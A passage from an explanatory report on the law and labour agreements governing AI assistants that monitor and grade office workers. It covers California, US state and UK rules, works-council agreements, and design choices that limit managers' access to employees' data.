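Newsom signed a second relevant law, AB 1883, on the same day. Tobey and colleagues' article gives its number as AB 1833, but the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) confirms the correct one. The law bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system, such as readings from a brain-sensing headset. It gives no start date, so it should apply from 1 January 2027 under the general rule that the law firm Wiley describes in *California Closes Legislative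 Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

For an office assistant, this ban is broader than the EU's, which covers only biometric data. California defines surveillance tools to include any system that collects employees' communications. An assistant that reads a handler's emails and reports that she seems resentful is probably illegal in California, though not under the EU ban. The 2024 version of Copilot, which could infer emotions in meetings, would also have been a problem in California.

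The difference between describing a worker's letters and describing her feelings can be small. "Her letters don't apologise for delays" describes the letters, but "she has lost patience with customers" describes her feelings. The insurer should tell the model not to describe feelings and search a sample of summaries for words such as "frustrated" and "unhappy". The law allows tools that ensure safety, which might cover a system that detects tired drivers but would be hard to apply to claims letters. The penalty is up to $500 per violation.

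### Colorado, Illinois and New York

If the insurer's American staff work from home in other states, it has to check those states' laws as well.

| Place | What the law requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Notice of automated systems that influence important decisions, reasons after an adverse decision, and a chance to correct data and seek human review | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | No discriminatory use of AI in promotion, discipline, dismissal and other employment decisions, and notice to staff when an employer uses AI for them | Since 1 January 2026 |
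| New York State | Written notice to new staff that the employer monitors calls, email or internet use | Since May 2022 |
| New York City | A yearly independent bias audit and advance notice for tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions | Enforced since July 2023 |

Colorado's law has changed the most. The state passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one before the original took effect. The replacement drops the general duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination. It could still apply to a review drafted by software more easily than California's Act does, because software can influence a decision without being the primary reason for it. An assessor should check how the law defines an employment decision before assuming that it covers a bonus.

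Illinois also has a strict law on biometric data. If a meeting tool recognises speakers by their voices, the employer may need their written consent, and employees can sue for $1,000 or more per violation. This is a much stronger threat to employers than the $500 penalty in California's SB 947, which employees can't sue to collect.

Unlike SB 947, New York City's law covers promotion, but only when the tool's output outweighs or overrules the other criteria. Enforcement has been poor. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

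In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't cancel any state law, so employers still have to comply with these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### Monitoring guidance in the United Kingdom

Workers in the London office have more protection by default than those in Sacramento. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the insurer needs a lawful basis for processing their data there too. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance isn't law, but the regulator relies on it when judging complaints.

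Under the guidance, employers may monitor staff if they have a clear purpose and choose the least intrusive way to achieve it. They may monitor secretly only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected crime. People also expect more privacy at home, according to the guidance, which matters for an assistant that records activity in the same way wherever someone works. As in the EU, employers must carry out an impact assessment for high-risk monitoring. One example in the guidance is performance management that could cost someone money, which clearly covers the insurer's score.

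In February 2024 the regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres. Serco hadn't shown why it couldn't use something less intrusive, such as ID cards. The insurer would face the same question about reading everyone's chat messages when it could look at a sample of claims files.

### Automated decisions after the Data (Use and Access) Act

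The UK has moved away from the EU's narrow grounds for solely automated decisions. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer can make most such decisions on ordinary grounds, including its legitimate interests, if it provides safeguards. It has to tell the person about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use special categories of data, so the relaxed rules might not apply if a drafted review reflects an email about someone's health. This is another reason to keep the assistant out of staff mailboxes.

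A decision is solely automated under the Act if no person had "meaningful involvement" in it. The Act requires employers to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, but it doesn't set a minimum time or a list of checks. A London manager who signs a grade without reading it probably isn't meaningfully involved. The insurer would have to give the employee the safeguards, which its current comment procedure doesn't provide. If the manager formed a real view of the grade, these safeguards wouldn't apply, but the employee could still ask for a copy of their data. Since June 2026, firms have also had to handle data protection complaints themselves and acknowledge each one within 30 days.

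The regulator has been revising its guidance to match the Act, so an assessor should be wary of any advice written before February 2026 about automated decisions in the UK, including the relevant part of the 2023 monitoring guidance.

Ordinary employment law may help London staff more than any of this. An employer currently needs a fair reason and a reasonable procedure to dismiss someone who has worked there for at least two years. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this period to six months from January 2027. A tribunal would probably ask whether the handler had a chance to improve and whether her manager could give a better explanation for the grade than that the system proposed it.

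Unions want rules aimed at the software. In 2024 the Trades Union Congress, the main federation of British unions, published a model bill that would require employers to consult staff before using AI for important decisions, explain those decisions individually and have a person reconsider them on request. The Labour government had promised consultation and negotiation over new surveillance technology in its Make Work Pay plan, but the Employment Rights Act does not include this. The insurer could therefore introduce its monthly score in London with far less negotiation than in Germany, unless the London staff have a recognised union that can raise it.

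## Choosing designs and agreements that shift power

German law lets the works council block much of the insurer's system, but it doesn't specify what the council should ask for instead. The most useful requests would shift the power to see the data, set the measure, contest a result and keep the gains. At present the insurer's management holds all four powers. Managers see every summary, the firm chose the target of 75, nobody has to answer an employee's comment, and the firm can raise the target if the assistant saves time.

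### Summaries only the worker sees

The insurer could send each Monday summary only to the person it describes. The claims handler could use hers to plan her week or to remember in June what she did in February, and she would have no reason to write her emails with the summary in mind. Deutsche Telekom's agreements with its German works councils similarly let employees see their own performance data and choose whether to share it with their team leader, who may not ask for it.

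The ban on asking for scores helps, but people may still volunteer them. If the three best scorers in a team of nine show the manager their scores, the manager can infer that the other six did worse. The best of those six then gains by sharing too, and so on, until only the lowest scorer hasn't shared. A summary without a score is safer because managers can't easily rank people by a few paragraphs of text.

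The main drawback of keeping summaries private is that a manager loses an early sign that someone is overloaded. Administrators can also usually search stored copies, so the firm should say who else can open them.

### Group figures and how they leak

Deutsche Telekom also releases performance figures only for groups of five or more people. These figures can show that a department is falling behind without ranking anyone in it. But as with figures on Copilot use, someone can still work out one person's score by subtracting the total for one group from the total for a group that also includes that person.

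Take a team of five with an average score of 72. One person leaves, and the firm publishes a new average of 75 for the other four. Five people at 72 have 360 points between them and four at 75 have 300, so the person who left scored 60. If *A*₅ and *A*₄ are the two averages,

leaver's score = 5*A*₅ − 4*A*₄.

The estimate is exact only if the other four scores stayed the same. If their average rose by one point, the estimate is off by four points, which is still close enough to tell a 60 from an 80. Rounding both averages to whole numbers adds an error of at most 4.5 points. Rounding them to the nearest five adds an error of up to 22.5 points, which hides the person's score well but makes the averages much less useful.

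A minimum group size of five would hide the second average here, but the same subtraction still reveals the leaver's score when a team of six shrinks to five. If a newcomer replaces someone on a team of five, five times the change in the average gives the difference between their scores. Anyone can also work out a hidden team's average if the firm publishes the averages for the whole department and for every other team in it.

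The insurer could therefore wait until at least two people have left before it publishes a team's figure again, so that a manager can work out only their combined score. Whenever it hides one team's figure in a department, it should hide a second team's. Even then, a manager can't tell from an average which team members need help.

### A curtain in a phone factory

Hiding individuals inside a group can also improve the work. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see across the whole floor. Students working undercover on the assembly lines found that operators hid useful shortcuts because managers blamed any problem on whoever departed from the official method.

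Bernstein had planned to test making the lines more visible. But when engineers hung a curtain between two lines, an operator said they could be much more productive with curtains all the way round, so Bernstein tested that idea instead. For five months, curtains enclosed two randomly chosen lines on both the day and night shifts, while fourteen other lines carried on as before.

Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while the other lines stayed at 218 to 219. Bernstein describes the increase as up to 10–15% and estimates it at about 7% to 12% in his statistical models. It is unlikely that workers improved just because they knew they were being studied, since the night shift believed the curtains were there for the day shift, and its output rose even more, from 212 to 247.

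Behind the curtain, operators swapped stations to clear bottlenecks and taught each other their jobs. They copied down error messages in English, which most of them couldn't read, and posted translations beside the computers so they didn't have to wait for an engineer.

Managers could still track each line's output electronically, but they could no longer see how the workers produced it. This is harder to copy in an office, where results are harder to count than phones, and the experiment covered only two lines in one factory. The insurer could still try something similar by withholding the assistant's summaries of a team's chats from the team's manager, while continuing to check complaints and a sample of finished files.

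### Short retention

If the insurer deleted each Monday summary after 30 days, it would hold about 1,500 at any time, compared with 18,720 after a year without deletion, so a manager looking for reasons to dismiss someone would have much less to search.

Employees sometimes need old records more than the firm does. A handler who thinks the scoring system disadvantages women would want a year of scores, and some laws require employers to keep the data behind automated decisions. A sensible compromise is to delete summaries quickly but keep the evidence used in formal decisions, with restricted access, until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed.

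An agreement should state in days how long the employer may keep data. Thalia Theater's *Betriebsvereinbarung zur Pilotierung von Microsoft M365*, a 2025 works agreement at a Hamburg theatre, sets its deletion periods as maximums and requires the theatre to delete data earlier if it no longer needs them. But the annex that should list these periods only refers to those set by law, so an employee can't tell from it when the theatre will delete a chat message.

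### A wall between help and evaluation

People get more from an assistant if they can ask it basic questions without worrying about their performance review. Keeping help separate from evaluation means that no information the assistant collects while helping someone can be used to score, grade or warn them. In Germany, after a dispute before an arbitration board, Amazon's Alexa business agreed with its works council in 2020 not to use algorithm-generated performance data to promote or dismiss people. In the United Kingdom, the parcel company Parcelforce agreed in 2021 not to use driver-tracking technology as a disciplinary tool.

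No insurer would agree to ignore a record of serious misconduct, such as a handler using the assistant to help approve false claims for a friend. Boliden, a Swedish mining company, has a good model for such exceptions. Its Wi-Fi system tracks workers under anonymous numbers, and the company can reveal a name only in an emergency, after a union representative enters a password. The insurer could similarly require both HR and the works council to approve any search of someone's prompts.

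Employers should use technical barriers as well as rules to keep workers' prompts out of performance reviews. A manager who has read that a claims handler asked for help with a simple policy clause can't forget it when grading the handler, so the reviewing tool should have no access to prompts.

### Correcting the record first

The claims handler could fix much of what is wrong with her review if she saw the evidence before her manager did. She would add the training sessions and the two trainees' names, and the manager would read the corrected version before choosing a grade. If she could only comment afterwards, the manager would already have anchored on a grade of 2.

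Letting workers see the record without letting them change it may do less to shift power. *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) reports a field experiment at a large US gas utility. Sensors in mechanics' trucks and devices produced three daily measures of how the mechanics used their time, which at first only supervisors could see. Mechanics at four work centres then gained access to their own and their teammates' figures, while those at seven other centres did not.

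Time classed as nonproductive fell by 11% compared with the other centres, but productive time didn't clearly rise. One participant said that the data led people to "conform, not excel". The mechanics mostly tried not to stand out for wasted time. An office that shows people their numbers and changes nothing else should expect the same. Their supervisors could still see everything, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only the worker has the data.

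A right to correct also favours people who are confident and write well. Others may not bother, or may not want to seem difficult. The insurer could reduce this problem by asking every employee what is wrong and what is missing. Employees shouldn't be able to delete a fair criticism, so a disputed entry should stay in the record with their reply beside it.

### An appeal outside the reporting line

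The manager who signed a review and that manager's boss both have a reason to defend it. IBM Germany has another route for complaints about AI tools. Under a 2020 agreement, an AI Ethics Council of AI experts, management and employee representatives discusses them and can correct an AI system's recommendations.

Outsiders know less about the work, so a panel at the insurer should include an experienced handler from another team. If 5% of the 360 non-managers appealed after each round of reviews, a panel of three spending two hours on each case would need 108 hours of staff time per round. The firm should publish how many results the panel changes. A figure near zero could mean that the grading is excellent or that the panel always sides with managers, and rereading a few rejected appeals would help show which.

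### Setting the measure and sharing the gains

An appeal can raise the handler's grade, but the next month's score will still leave out training. All six choices concern who sees the data and who can contest a result, so staff also need a say in the design if they are to influence how the score is measured.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) is an OECD study conducted in three German manufacturing firms. Workers tried a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could change both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the system and agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

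Aloisi and De Stefano slightly overstate the result when they write that consultation in this experiment "preserved productivity gains". The participants judged that the gains would survive, but nobody ran the agreed design in a working factory, so the study is better evidence that the two sides can agree than that their agreement would work.

Workers have also helped to design real tools. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl describes software that the British telecommunications company BT built, with input from its engineers, to assign them repair jobs. The software matched jobs to engineers more accurately and saved money, and the engineers could still influence their schedules and deal with unexpected problems.

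Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas had to change a tool after an employer introduced it. They had always chosen the order in which they cleaned their rooms, but the tool, a phone app, chose it for them. Their union, which in 2018 had won the right to bargain over new technology, asked for the app's data. A member's son wrote a program to search the data for days when someone had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed, and within a couple of months the union had found hundreds of such days. The housekeepers also mapped the zigzag routes the app gave them and showed the maps to its developers in a bargaining session. They won back control over the order of their work, and the union can now check workloads more easily.

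The data collected on the housekeepers was also evidence of their employer's conduct. Adams-Prassl proposes giving worker representatives ongoing access to such data in machine-readable form, if the individuals concerned consent. At the insurer, a works council with this access could check whether people who train colleagues lose bonuses.

Agreements on monitoring most easily overlook the question of who keeps the gains. If the assistant saves each of the insurer's 160 claims handlers half an hour a day, the firm gains 80 hours a day, the equivalent of ten full-time jobs. It could cut ten jobs, raise the target, pay everyone more or give handlers time for training and difficult claims. At a German logistics company, the works council got an agreement that stopped management from using new software to reduce employment or raise performance targets. Unions at the Japanese retail group AEON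 have sought a share of the gains through higher wages.

### What unions and works councils have agreed

The table lists further clauses in signed agreements that an office could adapt.

| Agreement | Main clauses | Power it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, Germany | No use of workforce analytics to monitor individuals; managers can't open staff calendars; a joint expert group reviews analytics tools | Who sees the data |
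| Thalia Theater, Germany, 2025 | No performance or behaviour monitoring through Microsoft 365, with listed exceptions; Viva Insights switched off; the works council can inspect the settings | Who sees the data |
| IBM Japan, 2024 | The company explains to the union how AI affects salary reviews, and negotiates if questions arise | Who sets the measure |
| Spanish banking, 2021 | No decisions based only on automated variables; a right to ask for human intervention | Who can contest a result |
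| UPS and the Teamsters, United States, 2023 | Location and vehicle data can't be the sole basis for discipline | Who can contest a result |
| Royal Mail, United Kingdom, 2020 | Consultation at the design stage; trials of at most 90 days with agreed success criteria | Who sets the measure |

Thalia Theater's agreement fits the insurer's situation most closely because it covers ordinary office software. It lists every application that staff may use, and the works council must agree before the theatre adds another. Copilot isn't on the list. The theatre may record training sessions and talks, but must warn people first and let them switch off their cameras and type their questions.

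The IBM Japan agreement took about five years. In 2019 the company introduced software that assessed employees on 40 items for salary reviews, and at first it refused to disclose the items. The union complained to Tokyo's labour relations commission in 2020, and the two sides settled in 2024, after staff had gone through several pay rounds.

Templates can save a smaller works council some of this work. GDD (2026), a German data protection association, has published one for AI meeting transcripts, with safeguards against biometric identification and against outside AI bots taking data from a call. In the United States, *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), training material from the public-sector union AFSCME, suggests requiring employers to independently verify "any automated inference" and never use it as the sole basis for discipline. It also suggests bargaining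 before an employer starts, expands or modifies monitoring. Bargaining over changes matters for an assistant that can gain a new function in a routine update.

An agreement that only bars employers from using a copilot's output as the "sole basis" for a performance review gives staff weak protection, because a manager's signature on the copilot's draft already adds a second basis. Requiring managers to record their own grade before they see the draft would protect staff better.

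### Whether employers keep to the agreements

Very little research shows how well employers comply with agreements on technology. DAIR Institute's *Contract Language* points to an inventory at the University of California at Berkeley with technology clauses from more than 175 agreements, but the clauses don't show what employers did after signing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, notes that the influence of worker representation on how firms adopt AI "remains largely unstudied".

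The Las Vegas case suggests that breaches can easily go unnoticed. The hotel's contract had a clear limit on rooms, yet software helped to break it hundreds of times, and the union could count the breaches only once it had the data. The works council at the German logistics company won good terms but had no continuing part in running the system, largely because management knew much more about how the system worked.

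In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's survey of 1,634 US union members, 42% didn't know whether their contract had a clause on automated management or surveillance, and 38% said it did. Members with a right to correct data were more likely to say that they understood the technology and had a say in it. Limits on data collection weren't linked to either response, perhaps because people rarely notice when data isn't collected. The survey doesn't establish that the clauses caused these differences.

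The insurer's works council should therefore ask for evidence as well as promises. It could inspect the settings every quarter and after each major update, read the log of who searched for whom, and check in ten random reviews whether the manager's own grade came first. Parcelforce's agreement gives union representatives the same training in its tracking system as depot managers. Similar training would make the council's inspections much more useful.

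### The employer's case

Employers have good reasons to want some data on individual workers. If somebody leaks a customer's medical file, an insurer has to find out who opened it, and group averages can't show that. This justifies keeping a file-access log that only security staff can search, but not showing managers how quickly people answer email.

Coaching is a stronger argument for letting managers see individual work, because somebody needs to notice when a new handler misreads the same policy clause every week. But the data may help most where managers are weakest. In Bernstein and Li's experiment, direct access to the data changed behaviour more among mechanics who felt poorly supported by their supervisors. A manager can also coach a new handler without a score, by reading three of her letters with her each week.

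Individual figures can also protect staff from unfair treatment by colleagues and from favouritism. Without them, a handler might leave every difficult claim to colleagues, and a manager might give the best grades to friends. Unions sometimes want these records for the same reason. The insurer could let the works council and HR see how many difficult claims each person handles, with codes in place of names, and identify someone only if the imbalance is large.

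Negotiation also takes time and reduces flexibility. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), advice from a body for heads of HR, warns that a bad agreement can lock a company into terms that are hard to uphold. It recommends agreements on categories of AI use instead of named products, because products change. This is good advice for both sides if the categories are precise. "Productivity tools" could include almost anything, but "software that writes about a named employee" would cover a new scoring function whatever the vendor calls it.

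The toolkit also tells employers to involve works councils early, because councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother work. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports a similar link from a study by Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute. Companies that already get on well with their staff may be more likely to involve the council, so involving it may not explain the whole difference.

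Consultation is also less common than employers' answers suggest. According to TUAC, 63% of firms in the OECD's survey said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, but these firms mainly consulted managers. Aloisi and De Stefano add that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence. By then the firm has usually signed the contract and paid for the software.

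### When a firm gains from seeing less

A firm can profit from limiting what its managers can see when it can judge results without watching the work, its staff know improvements that managers don't, and staff would waste effort on hiding things or looking good if managers watched. The curtained lines met all three conditions. The insurer's underwriters probably meet the second and third, since they may write less frank notes if a model grades them. The first is harder to meet because a bad decision on a risk may take years to show.

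The firm also has to convince people that it won't look. Otherwise they may hold back what they know, as workers do in Cullen and colleagues' model. A manager can easily break a promise, and an administrator can reverse a setting in a minute. As the CHRO Association explains, a works agreement binds the employer for a set term and takes months to end. Employers complain about these constraints, but they also make the agreement more credible than a promise or a setting.

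In other cases the firm gains from monitoring staff more closely, and the staff are worse off. If close monitoring makes handlers more anxious but they neither slow down nor leave, the firm has no financial reason to stop. The same is true if a model's harsh grades save €80,000 in bonuses and nobody complains, or if records of skilled work make it cheaper to replace the people who did it. Junior staff with few other job offers are most at risk.

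Voluntary restraint won't help much in these cases, so limits have to come from law or bargaining. Pressure seems to matter in bargaining. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's survey, members were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause on automated management or surveillance if their union had prepared to strike. The difference was about the same if their union had invited members into the negotiations. In Las Vegas, technology was one of the three main issues members were willing to strike over in 2018.

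### Two configurations of the same software

The insurer could use the same language model for either arrangement below. The first keeps its current system and spells out what the firm is free to do with it. The second combines the choices above.

| Setting | Close to the warehouse | Far from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Monday summary | Goes to the manager | Goes only to the employee and contains no score |
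| Sources for reviews | Email, chat, calendars, transcripts and the claims system | The claims system, a random sample of files, and work the employee adds |
| Score and target | A monthly score for each person, a secret formula and a target of 75 | Quarterly team figures with published criteria and no individual target |
| Drafted review | The model proposes a grade and the manager signs | The manager writes a grade first, and the model then helps with the text |
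| Correction | A comment after signing, which nobody has to answer | A week to correct the record before the manager opens it |
| Appeal | To the same manager | To a panel outside the reporting line, which answers within 14 days |
| Retention | Summaries stay as long as the person works there | 30 days for summaries; evidence for a grade stays until any appeal ends |
| New functions | The firm switches them on when it likes | A 90-day trial, then agreement with the works council |
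| Time saved | The target rises | Half is set aside for training and difficult claims |

Under the first arrangement, the claims handler's manager opens her draft in June, sees a score of 61 and a proposed grade of 2, and signs it between two meetings. The handler loses part of her bonus, while the two people she trained reach their target. In the autumn she tells her manager that she is too busy to train anyone else.

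Under the second, the record shows that she closed 70 claims a month. She adds that she was also training two people, which explains the number, and both trainees confirm it. Her manager, who asked her to do the training, has to choose a grade before the model writes anything. The manager might still give her a 2, but she could then appeal to a panel whose members have no reason to defend that grade.

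If each of the 360 employees spends half an hour on corrections and 5% appeal, the second arrangement takes 288 hours per round of reviews, or 48 minutes per person, not counting managers' own checks. Managers would also take longer to notice a handler who is struggling and tells nobody, since the first sign might be a complaint or a poor letter in the sample. To find out sooner, her manager would have to talk to her.
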